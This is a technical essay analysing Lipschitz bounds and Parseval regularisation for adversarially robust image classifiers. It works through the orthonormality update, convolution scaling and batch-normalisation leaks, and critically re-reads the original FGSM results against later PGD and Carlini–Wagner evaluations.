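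Computing the exact value is NP-hard in the worst case, but good upper bounds are still possible. Pintore and Després proved a simple one for ℓ∞. Every weight is replaced by its absolute value, the matrices are multiplied together, and the bound is the largest row sum of the product. It is never larger than the product of the matrices' separate largest row sums, and for the matrices A and B above it is exactly 1. Scaman and Virmaux's tighter bound, shown in their rows of the table, uses the worst pattern of switches between each pair of neighbouring matrices. For AlexNet, with different weights from those that Szegedy and colleagues used, this lowered the bound from 36.2 million to 5.45 million, which is still too large for a useful certificate.

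Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed LipSDP, a method for computing tighter bounds. It uses only one fact about each activation function, that the slope between any two points on its graph lies between 0 and 1. From this fact and the weights, it computes the smallest bound it can establish by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that can be solved reliably. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than earlier methods.

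Fazlyab and colleagues thought these bounds were almost equal to the true Lipschitz constants because the bounds were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound. But for ReLU networks, that norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x, so its constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. The bounds may well be close to the true constants, but this comparison doesn't show that they are.

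The main obstacle is computing time. LipSDP took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and over 12 minutes on one with 3,000. Later methods break the problem into stages. One of them, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends it to local constants, with computing times that grow only slightly faster than linearly. The plain product remains in use because it is easy to compute and to constrain during training. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) works with products of layer norms partly because the exact constant is hard to compute.

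### Parts that escape the scheme

Batch normalisation is a standard component of image classifiers. After training, it subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation σ and multiplies by a learned factor γ. This operation is linear, and its constant is roughly the largest value of |γ|/σ over all channels, so Scaman and Virmaux are right to list it among the layers with an explicit constant. But nothing keeps this constant small, and a channel with σ = 0.01 and γ = 1 amplifies changes a hundredfold.

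Batch normalisation can also undo a constraint on the layer before it. If we divide that layer's weights by 10, the standard deviation of its output falls by a factor of 10, and the normalisation restores the original size. A penalty on the weight matrix then lowers the matrix's norm but barely changes the function the network computes. During training, the output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch, because the mean and standard deviation are computed from the whole batch.

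Self-attention, the core of the transformer networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, is a harder case. Its input is a list of vectors, which in an image classifier represent patches of the image. Each output is a weighted average of transformed versions of these vectors, and the weights depend on inner products between the vectors. The inputs therefore multiply one another, and the slope grows with their size. For example, if the list is the three numbers 0, t and −t, and every learned weight is 1, then as the first number moves away from 0, the first output changes at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

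Standard self-attention thus has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, but it has one on any bounded set. Luo and colleagues collect several upper bounds on that constant, which grow with the length of the list and the size of the inputs. Khromov and Singh could not report a product of layer constants for the vision transformer they trained on ImageNet, only the slopes they observed.

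## How Parseval regularisation works

Cisse and colleagues tried to train networks in which every hidden layer (fully connected, convolutional or residual) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in ℓ2, so that the product of the layers' constants stays small.

Parseval networks exempt the last layer, which turns the final hidden values into class scores, from the limit. If the hidden layers keep to the limit, the last layer's spectral norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Weight decay, a standard penalty that adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, controls this norm. The spectral norm can't exceed the square root of that sum, so a last layer with ten rows of length 1 gives the network a constant of at most √10, or about 3.2. The last layer needs some freedom to spread the scores because the log-loss becomes small only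 when they are far apart. This freedom doesn't reduce the certified radius, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

### Why the rows are orthonormal

A layer that multiplies its input by W is 1-Lipschitz if the spectral norm of W is at most 1. To keep the norm within this bound, Cisse and colleagues required the rows of W to be orthonormal, which means that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. They considered it impractical to compute the norm after every training step and divide W by it whenever it exceeded 1, because finding the largest singular value of a general matrix takes too long to repeat that often.

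The entry of WWᵀ in row i and column j is the inner product of rows i and j of W, so the rows are orthonormal exactly when

WWᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, and the eigenvalues of I are all 1. Orthonormal rows therefore fix every singular value at 1, and nobody has to compute any of them.

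Limiting the length of each row is not enough, because the effects of rows that point in similar directions add up. The fully connected networks that Cisse and colleagues trained have hidden layers with 2,048 rows, and 2,048 identical rows of length 1 would stretch a vector by a factor of 45. They therefore distinguish their method from weight normalisation, which controls the length of each row separately.

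The argument about computing time in "Parseval Networks" didn't hold for long. The weights change little in one training step, so the direction that a matrix stretches most also changes little, and an estimate of it from the previous step needs only a small correction. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues updated such an estimate once per step, which took about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. But orthonormal rows do more than limit the spectral norm to 1. A matrix that meets only that limit can still shrink most directions almost to nothing, which affects what a smooth network can learn.

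### Parseval tight frames

The name comes from signal processing, where a set of vectors is called a Parseval tight frame if, for any vector y in the space, the squares of its inner products with the vectors in the set add up to ‖y‖². For example, three vectors in a plane, 120° apart and each of length √(2/3), have this property. Parseval's formula gives the same equality for the waves of a Fourier transform. A Parseval tight frame behaves like a set of perpendicular axes, although it can contain more vectors than the space has dimensions.

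Writing the three vectors as columns gives a matrix with orthonormal rows, (0.816, −0.408, −0.408) and (0, 0.707, −0.707). The matrix sends (1, 1, 1) to zero and preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). Any matrix with orthonormal rows and more columns than rows likewise sends some directions to zero and preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to them.

Strictly speaking, the columns form the frame, and only multiplication by Wᵀ preserves the length of every vector. *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks* (2024) draws this distinction for a filter that merges many channels into one. It classes the filter as the adjoint, or transpose, of a Parseval operator and "not literally Parseval". The distinction does not affect the Lipschitz constant, because a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm.

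### From the penalty to the update

An ordinary training step usually destroys orthonormality, because the gradient of the loss has no reason to respect it. Mathematicians know exact ways of returning to the set of matrices with orthonormal rows, the Stiefel manifold, but Cisse and colleagues judged them too slow for training neural networks. They started from a penalty instead:

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WWᵀ − I‖².

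Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and β is a small positive number. Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ − I is a row's squared length minus 1, and each other entry is the dot product of two different rows. The penalty is zero only if the rows are orthonormal.

Its gradient is 2β(WWᵀ − I)W. Cisse and colleagues left out the factor 2, which only changes the meaning of β. Subtracting their version of the gradient from W gives the update

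W ← W − β(WWᵀ − I)W = (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

Suppose W has a single row, of length ℓ. The update multiplies the row by 1 + β(1 − ℓ²), which lengthens it if ℓ < 1 and shortens it if ℓ > 1. If W instead has two rows r and s of length 1, with inner product c, the update replaces r by r − βcs and s by s − βcr, which slightly reduces their overlap.

Both corrections seem to matter, though the direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning rather than adversarial robustness. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the penalty to agents that learn a sequence of tasks, to keep them able to learn. On simulated robot tasks, correcting only the angles between rows helped more than correcting only their lengths, but neither helped as much as the full penalty.

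Cisse and colleagues print the condition and the penalty with WᵀW in place of WWᵀ, and Luo and colleagues repeat this in their 2026 review. A matrix with fewer rows than columns can't meet the condition in that form. In the example with three vectors in a plane, WᵀW is a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 2, so it can't equal the identity. The slip doesn't affect training, because the two versions of the penalty differ only by a constant, β/2 times the difference between the numbers of columns and rows, and so have the same gradient.

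### One training step

Each step of Parseval training has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images, for the weight matrices and for the branch weights α of the residual blocks.
2. Move the weight matrices and α a short distance against the gradient, as in ordinary training.
3. In each hidden layer, apply the update above to W once, either to all its rows or to a random sample of them.
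4. Replace α by the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Repeating part 3 until the penalty reached zero would make the rows exactly orthonormal after every step. Cisse and colleagues decided against this because it is slow and may move the weights far from where the gradient step put them.

Sampling rows saves time in large layers. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the full update takes about 17 billion multiplications. With 30% of the rows, which worked well in the fully connected networks, it takes about 1.5 billion. Convolutional layers have much smaller matrices, and the full update took negligible time there. However, a sampled update corrects the overlap between two rows only when both are in the sample, which happens in about 9% of steps.

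Sampling causes a further problem if a layer has more outputs than inputs. The first layer of the MNIST network has 2,048 rows but only 1,024 inputs, and 2,048 vectors in 1,024 dimensions can't all be perpendicular. The full update makes the columns orthonormal instead, which also gives a spectral norm of 1. With 30% sampling, the update corrects the length of each row in 30% of steps but each overlap between rows in only 9%, so it puts too much weight on making the rows long enough. If the rows have equal lengths and the singular values are equal, the two corrections balance on average at singular values of about 1.24, so the layer would exceed the limit even if the loss had no effect on its weights.

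### Averaging the branches

To keep residual blocks from doubling a change in their input, Parseval networks replace the sum x + φ(x) with the weighted average

α₁x + α₂φ(x), with α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ = 1.

If x changes by a distance d, the output changes by at most α₁d + α₂d = d. The same argument works for any number of branches and in any norm.

Training adjusts α along with the other weights, and part 4 of each step brings it back to the allowed values. Suppose a gradient step gives (0.9, 0.3), which adds up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each number gives the nearest allowed pair, (0.8, 0.2). Dividing both by 1.2 would give (0.75, 0.25), which is slightly farther away. If the subtraction would make a number negative, that number is set to zero and the others are reduced until the sum is 1. For example, (1.3, 0.1) becomes (1, 0), which switches φ off. With more branches, finding the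 right amount to subtract requires sorting the numbers, but this still takes very little time. Unlike the orthonormality of the rows, this constraint holds exactly after every step.

Averaging the two branches can shrink the signal. With both weights at 0.5, a block in which φ contributes nothing halves its input, and twelve such blocks shrink it by a factor of 4,096. A network that learns α can avoid this by giving the direct branch more weight, but some later versions of the method don't allow it. When Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) reimplemented Parseval training to compare it with their own method in *Laplacian Networks*, they fixed both branch weights at 0.5 and applied the orthonormality update to all rows. Results labelled "Parseval" therefore don't always come from the same procedure.

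### What the update does to singular values

Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by its singular values and then rotates the result. The matrix WWᵀW uses the same directions and the same rotation as W, but with the cubes of the singular values. The update therefore leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value σ separately:

σ → (1 + β)σ − βσ³.

The update leaves a singular value of 1 unchanged. For small β, it raises values between 0 and 1 and lowers values moderately above 1. A value of exactly 0 is also unchanged, so the update can't restore a direction that the layer maps to zero, although the gradient of the loss may.

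The speed of convergence depends on β. If σ = 1 + e for a small deviation e, the next value is approximately 1 + (1 − 2β)e, so each update removes a fraction 2β of the deviation. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for their residual networks on CIFAR-10, which halves a deviation in about 1,150 updates. One pass through the 50,000 training images (an epoch) takes 391 updates with batches of 128, so halving a deviation takes about three epochs. For SVHN, a much larger collection of photographs of house numbers, they used β = 0.0001. An epoch there has about 4,600 updates, so a deviation halves in three quarters of an epoch.

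Small singular values recover more slowly. With β = 0.0003, a value of 0.01 takes about 13,500 updates, or 35 epochs, to reach 0.5. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs.

Meanwhile, the gradient of the loss keeps changing the singular values. If it raises a singular value σ by a constant amount p at every step, σ settles where the Parseval update cancels this increase, at β(σ³ − σ) = p. With β = 0.0003, an increase of only 0.0018 per step is enough to hold σ at 2.

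The balance shifts during training because Cisse and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which scales the gradient steps, but kept β constant. On CIFAR-10 the learning rate fell in three stages from 0.1 to 0.0008. A gradient that held σ at 2 at the start therefore has 1/125 of its initial effect at the end, and σ settles at about 1.02. The last stage lasted 40 epochs, long enough for a deviation to halve more than 13 times. The constraint may therefore be loose for much of the training but tight in the finished network.

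This could help explain two reports that seem to conflict. Cisse and colleagues found the singular values of their trained layers tightly concentrated around 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, warned that the weights may be far from orthonormal when β is small, particularly if training stops early, and saw this in their own MNIST experiments. They still found the method useful for regularisation. The two groups may also have used different values of β. Cisse and colleagues chose theirs on validation data for their fully connected networks and didn't report it.

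### The Björck–Bowie iteration

With β = 1/2, the factor 1 − 2β is zero, so the update leaves a deviation of only about 1.5e². A singular value of 0.5 then goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four updates. Anil and colleagues point out that this update is the simplest form of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthonormal matrix closest to a given one. According to Brau and colleagues, using a penalty with the right step size is equivalent to running the projection algorithm for only a few steps.

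With a large β, the update can diverge if the initial singular values are too large. For example, when β = 1/2, one update takes a singular value of 2.5 to about −4.1, and its size then grows without limit. Initially scaling the matrix so that its norm is at most 1 prevents this, and every singular value above zero then converges to 1. With β = 0.0003, the update diverges only for singular values above about 80.

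Computing time may explain why Cisse and colleagues made only one update per gradient step, but it doesn't explain their small β, because an update with β = 1/2 takes as much computation as one with β = 0.0003. If a gradient step moved a singular value from 1 to 1.01, a single full update with β = 1/2 would bring it back to within 0.0002 of 1. They chose β by performance on validation images, so it balanced the constraint against the fit to the data. Anil and colleagues instead ran the iteration inside the network whenever it computed its output, so the gradient took the constraint into account, and they increased the number of iterations at the end of training. This approach leads to the exact constraints of later networks.

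### Convolutions

A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters is equivalent to two operations. The first copies the 3 × 3 patch around each position, across all input channels, into a vector. The second multiplies each vector by a matrix W with one row per output channel and nine columns per input channel. Cisse and colleagues applied their update to W, which is the layer's kernel reshaped into a matrix.

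If W has orthonormal rows, multiplying by W doesn't lengthen a vector, but copying the input into patches can. With a 3×3 kernel, each number in the input belongs to up to nine patches, so copying can multiply the squared length by up to nine and the length by up to three. Dividing the layer's output by 3 therefore keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. In general, the divisor is the square root of the number of positions in the kernel.

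Cisse and colleagues worked out the divisor for one-dimensional signals, where a filter of width 2k + 1 requires division by √(2k + 1). *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) gives a two-dimensional version, which also covers filters that skip positions. If a 3 × 3 filter moves two positions at a time, each number belongs to at most four patches, so the divisor is only √4 = 2.

The bound is valid but often far from tight. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the norm of a convolution is at least the spectral norm of its reshaped kernel and at most the copying factor times that norm. For a 3 × 3 Parseval layer, the true Lipschitz constant after the division therefore lies between 1/3 and 1.

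Both extremes occur. Take one input channel, one output channel and nine weights of 1/3, which form a row of length 1. After the division by 3, the filter averages the nine pixels in each patch. It leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged away from the edges, so its constant is practically 1 on a large image. A kernel with a weight of 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere would copy the image exactly without the division, but the division makes every change in the image three times smaller. Ten such layers would shrink a change by a factor of about 59,000.

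Other kernels lose signal too. The squared singular values of a convolution add up to the sum of the squared entries of its full matrix. For any 3 × 3 layer with orthonormal rows, as many output channels as input channels and filters that wrap around at the edges, that matrix contains each row of W once for every position in the image. The average squared singular value is therefore exactly 1 before the division and 1/9 after it. With a single central weight, every singular value is 1/3. A blurring kernel passes some patterns at nearly full strength, but it must shrink others to much less than a third of their strength.

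An experiment with an exact version of the constraint fits this calculation. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) used the Björck–Bowie algorithm to make the reshaped kernel fully orthonormal, then scaled it down. In the layer they examined, training pushed many of the convolution's singular values towards zero. They attributed this to the loose bound, which favours convolutions with low Lipschitz constants and so limits what the network can express.

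*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* drops the requirement that the rows be perpendicular and instead divides W by an upper bound on its norm. This leaves more freedom in choosing the filters, but the method still has to compensate for the copying. Another option is to apply the penalty to the full matrix of the convolution, but Brau and colleagues note that the penalty then loses its convergence property. Exactly orthogonal convolutions came later and required a different construction.

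### Where the guarantee leaks

The Parseval penalty ensures a spectral norm of at most 1 only if the rows are exactly orthonormal. Cisse and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constants of their layers as constrained to be smaller than 1, and Luo and colleagues write that the penalty ensures a spectral norm of at most 1, but training with a small β leaves some singular values above 1. Even small excesses multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers has a norm of 1.01, the bound for the network is 1.32, which does little harm, but if each has a norm of 1.1, the bound is 14. Measuring the norms of all the layers after training would still give a valid bound, but Cisse and colleagues reported no certified radii.

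Batch normalisation could do much more damage. Cisse and colleagues list it as a default setting for the ordinary networks in their comparison, but they don't state whether the Parseval versions of the residual networks kept it. Several later researchers assume the Parseval versions did. Tsuzuku and colleagues write that batch normalisation cancels the regularisation of the weights, and that earlier work, including Parseval networks, ignored its effect on the Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) and Lassance (2020), in *Graphs for deep learning representations*, also conclude that Parseval training doesn't strictly enforce its constraint because it disregards these layers.

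If the networks did contain batch normalisation, it could have undone the division by 3, since it restores the size of a signal that the previous layer scaled down. That would triple the bound at each such layer, raising it to about 3.5 billion over twenty layers. Li and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their networks partly because it isn't necessarily 1-Lipschitz.

Normalising the images also affects the Lipschitz constant. For CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues subtracted the mean of each colour channel and divided by its standard deviation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the division makes every perturbation four times larger before it reaches the first layer. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in the normalised values then has a Lipschitz constant of up to 4 in the original pixel values.

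The remaining gap is a mismatch between norms. Cisse and colleagues constrained the Euclidean length of the rows, with the stated aim of robustness in ℓ2, but tested their networks with FGSM in ℓ∞. A layer can be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and still strongly amplify changes in ℓ∞. For example, a row of length 1 with 2,048 equal weights has a Lipschitz constant of about 45 in ℓ∞.

An ℓ2 guarantee implies only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Even a network that was exactly 1-Lipschitz in the original pixel values would need a margin of about 2.5 to guarantee its label against every such perturbation, compared with about 0.7 for the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Cisse and colleagues noted that rescaling each row until its absolute weights add up to less than 1 would target ℓ∞ directly, but they didn't try it.

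## What the Parseval experiments showed

### Networks, baselines and attack

Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval training on two kinds of network. The simpler kind, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, has four fully connected hidden layers of 2,048 units each and a classification layer. The other is the wide residual network, which has fewer layers than a standard residual network but more channels in each. They trained 28-layer versions on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and a smaller 16-layer version on SVHN.

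Each Parseval network had an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture. The ordinary residual networks used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's values to zero during training. Cisse and colleagues chose this combination because it had given the best accuracy and robustness in preliminary runs, so the baseline was reasonably strong. They also trained a partial version of the Parseval residual network, with the orthonormality update but the usual sums in its residual blocks.

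The researchers trained every residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a second time with adversarial training, replacing half of the images in each batch with versions perturbed by FGSM. They drew the perturbation sizes at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. They don't give the unit, but it is probably one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Cisse and colleagues tested the networks only against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. They defended this choice as common practice and added that FGSM examples made for one network often fool others, so the attack also represents an opponent who doesn't know the target network.

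### The signal-to-noise scale

Cisse and colleagues reported the strength of the attack as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂).

A higher ratio means a weaker attack. The four levels in the paper's main table are 50, 45, 40 and 33 dB, which correspond to perturbations with about 0.3%, 0.6%, 1% and 2.2% of the image's length.

FGSM changes every number in the image by ε, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33 dB, ε is about 2.2% of the root-mean-square value of those numbers. The result depends on whether the ratio is computed from the raw pixel values or the normalised ones that enter the network, and Cisse and colleagues don't state which they used. Raw CIFAR-10 values between 0 and 1 have a root-mean-square value of about 0.54, which gives an ε of 0.012, or about 3/255. Normalised values have a root-mean-square value of about 1, which gives an ε of 0.022.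 Multiplying by the standard deviation of about 0.25 converts this to 0.0056, or about 1.4/255, on the raw scale.

Under either reading, the strongest attack in the table is less than half the size of the 8/255 perturbation that later became standard, which corresponds to about 25 dB on the raw scale and 18 dB on the normalised one. Cisse and colleagues printed sample images at 24.7 dB and below, but their table of accuracies stops at 33 dB. At their mildest level, 50 dB, each pixel value changes by less than half a brightness step even on the raw scale, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would undo the attack.

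### Accuracy under the one-step attack

The table gives the accuracy of the residual networks in percent. "Partial" means orthonormality without the weighted averages.

| Data and network | Clean | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| Partial Parseval | 95.82 | 91.85 | 88.56 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
| Full Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
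| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| Partial, adversarial training | 95.59 | 92.31 | 90.00 | 87.02 | 85.23 |
| Full, adversarial training | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Partial Parseval | 81.07 | 70.33 | 63.78 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Full Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
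| Ordinary, adversarial training | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| Partial, adversarial training | 80.34 | 69.27 | 62.93 | 53.21 | 52.60 |
| Full, adversarial training | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
| **SVHN** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| Partial Parseval | 97.91 | 97.55 | 96.35 | 93.73 | 89.09 |
| Full Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

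Without adversarial training, the full Parseval network beat the ordinary one at every attack strength on all three datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB, where accuracy rose from 44.62% to 55.41%. On all three datasets, the gain was smaller at the noisier 33 dB than at 40 dB. On CIFAR-10, for example, it fell from 5.1 percentage points to 1.9. Cisse and colleagues nevertheless write that the gap is significant "particularly in the high noise scenario".

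Part of the gain comes from better accuracy on unaltered images, where the Parseval network led the ordinary network by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. Compared with their accuracy on those images, the Parseval network lost 14.5 points at 40 dB and the ordinary network lost 19.0, so most of the advantage at that level reflects less damage from the attack. At 33 dB, the losses were nearly equal, at 27.2 and 28.4 points.

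Against the two weaker attacks, Parseval training alone did better than adversarial training alone on both CIFAR datasets. At 40 dB, adversarial training was ahead, and on CIFAR-10 at 33 dB it reached 84.87% accuracy, compared with 69.10% for Parseval training. This comparison probably overstates the robustness from adversarial training, because the networks were tested on the same one-step attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later showed that such training can leave a network with no defence against PGD.

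Several results go against the method. At 33 dB, the partial version did worse than the ordinary network on both CIFAR datasets, scoring 61.38% against 67.21% on CIFAR-10. The full version did much better in the same tests, which suggests that the weighted averages matter, as the theory predicts. But on SVHN, the partial version did slightly better than the full one at three of the four levels.

Combining Parseval training with adversarial training also gave mixed results. Cisse and colleagues call the combination effective against stronger attacks, and at 40 dB it was at least as good as either defence alone. On CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, however, the full Parseval network reached 39.56% accuracy with adversarial training and 41.19% without it, while the ordinary network with adversarial training reached 51.78%.

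Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks outperform ordinary ones on clean images from all datasets and reach 98.44% accuracy on SVHN. But on SVHN, their table gives 98.13% for the full Parseval network and 98.38% for the ordinary one, so the claim holds only for the two CIFAR datasets. Their 40-layer Parseval network reached 81.76% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the best published result for an ordinary wide residual network, 81.12%.

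"Parseval Networks" reports the results for fully connected networks as curves, without a table. Parseval training beat weight decay at all noise levels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST combining Parseval and adversarial training gave the most robust networks.

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) argue against controlling layer norms. As part of that argument, they read the same table as showing slight improvements in most cases and losses in some. "Slight" is fair for SVHN and for CIFAR-10 at 33 dB, but it understates the gain of nearly 11 points on CIFAR-100.

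### Singular values, training speed and dimensions

Cisse and colleagues checked whether the update kept singular values near 1 by plotting those of the weight matrices in the first and fourth layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. With Parseval training, the values clustered around 1. With plain gradient descent they spread widely, and with weight decay many were close to zero, especially in the fourth layer.

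They also measured how many dimensions the activations, the numbers a layer outputs, really occupy. A layer with 2,048 units could in principle spread its outputs over 2,048 perpendicular directions, but if the outputs for different images vary together, a few directions capture nearly all of the variation. Cisse and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture 99% of it, as a share of the total:

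| Layer | Weight decay | Weight decay and adversarial training | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 56.0% |

In a task with ten classes, the Parseval network used well over a thousand dimensions in the fourth layer, while the other two networks used about ten or fewer. Cisse and colleagues took this as a sign that Parseval networks make better use of their capacity. They also found that the images of a single class occupied 19.3% of the dimensions in that layer, compared with 56.0% for all images, and suggested that this makes the classes easier to separate.

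The constraint probably causes much of the difference directly, because it keeps the singular values away from zero. Robustness to FGSM also doesn't seem to require so many dimensions, since the adversarially trained network used as few as the ordinary one. Cisse and colleagues noticed this and concluded that adversarial training must make networks robust in another way.

The Parseval residual networks also reached a given accuracy on the CIFAR datasets in fewer epochs and less computing time than the ordinary networks. Cisse and colleagues suggested that near-orthonormal matrices make the optimisation easier, but they did not test this. The ordinary networks used dropout, which tends to slow training, and it is unclear whether the Parseval networks did too.

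### What the design can show

The experiments provide evidence that Parseval training usually made these networks harder to fool with one small gradient step, but much weaker evidence about robustness to the best attack of that size. If the gradient changes direction along the way, FGSM's single step can miss an adversarial example that a more careful search would find. One network may then score higher than another because FGSM fails on it more often, even if both have adversarial examples equally close by.

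Cisse and colleagues computed no certified radii, which would have guaranteed robustness to small changes for at least some images. They also didn't measure the Lipschitz constant of a whole network, or even estimate it from the steepest gradients at real images. The histograms show that the weight matrices were roughly as intended, but they don't cover the other parts of the network that can amplify a change. The experiments therefore don't establish that the Parseval networks were smoother overall, or that smoothness caused their better results. Faster optimisation and higher clean accuracy could account for some of the gain.

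The table gives one figure for each setting and doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives each CIFAR figure a standard error of up to half a percentage point, and random differences between training runs add to that. Gaps of 5 or 10 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences between the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 could be.

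### Later tests with stronger attacks

Several groups later trained Parseval networks as baselines for their own defences and attacked them with iterated methods. Tsuzuku and colleagues came closest to the original set-up, using the same 16-layer wide residual architecture on SVHN. They ran 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a short ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. With perturbations of length 0.5, the Parseval network's accuracy was 17.92%, slightly below the 20.98% of a network trained with weight decay.

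Perturbations of length 0.5 are no larger than those in the original experiments. SVHN pixel values average a little under 0.5 on the raw scale, so a perturbation at 33 dB has an ℓ2 length of about 0.6. Cisse and colleagues had measured accuracy of 88.47% for the Parseval network and 88.11% for the ordinary one under FGSM at that level. The networks came from separate training runs, but the drop of about 70 points in both cases shows that the one-step attack had revealed little about the nearest adversarial examples.

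In the same experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training kept 55.11% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5 and lost about two points on clean images. They could also certify a radius of more than 0.029 for over half of the test images, which they could not do for the Parseval network. They attributed the difference to their method enlarging the margins and constraining batch normalisation, which Parseval training ignores. The poor result for Parseval training is therefore weak evidence against smoothness itself.

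Lassance and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and ten training runs per method. They used a β of 0.01, more than thirty times the original value, and kept batch normalisation. Parseval training again did better on clean images, with an average error of 10.3%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary training.

The Parseval networks had a median accuracy of 1.72% against 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.01, and the ordinary networks had 1.18%. Lassance equates this ε with about 33 dB, which is roughly the strength at which Cisse and colleagues had measured accuracies near 70% under one step. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the networks tested with 20 steps were smaller and were trained without data augmentation.

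Lassance found a clearer benefit against transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes FGSM examples on one network and uses them on another. On examples made for a third network, the Parseval network classified 68.21% correctly and the ordinary one 61.49%. The gap was smaller when the examples came from a different third network, with scores of 73.87% and 72.51%. Cisse and colleagues had given this situation, in which the attacker has no access to the target network, as a reason for using FGSM.

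He also estimated the local slopes, which the original experiments had not measured, by adding random noise to 1,000 training images and recording the largest change in the output. At larger distances the Parseval networks changed less than the ordinary ones, but their slope rose quickly with distance. He took this as a sign of sharp transitions near the training images. Random noise seldom points in the steepest direction, so the true slopes were probably higher for both kinds of network.

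Parseval training improved accuracy on clean images but didn't make the networks more resistant to everyday damage such as blur, fog or sensor noise. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* reports an average error of 30.5% for Parseval training and 31.6% for ordinary training over 15 such corruptions. These averages are 20.3 points above the clean-image error for the Parseval networks and 19.7 points above it for the ordinary ones.

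In a third re-evaluation, *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) used the Parseval update to fine-tune smaller networks that had already undergone ordinary training. The table compares the three groups' results under PGD, as the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Data and network | Attack | Ordinary | Parseval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 16-layer wide residual | C&W, ℓ2 length 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | Tsuzuku and colleagues |
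| SVHN, 16-layer wide residual | C&W, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | Tsuzuku and colleagues |
| SVHN, 16-layer wide residual | C&W, ℓ2 length 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | Tsuzuku and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.72 | Lassance |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 21.34 | 27.91 | Yan and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 34.41 | 36.59 | Yan and colleagues |
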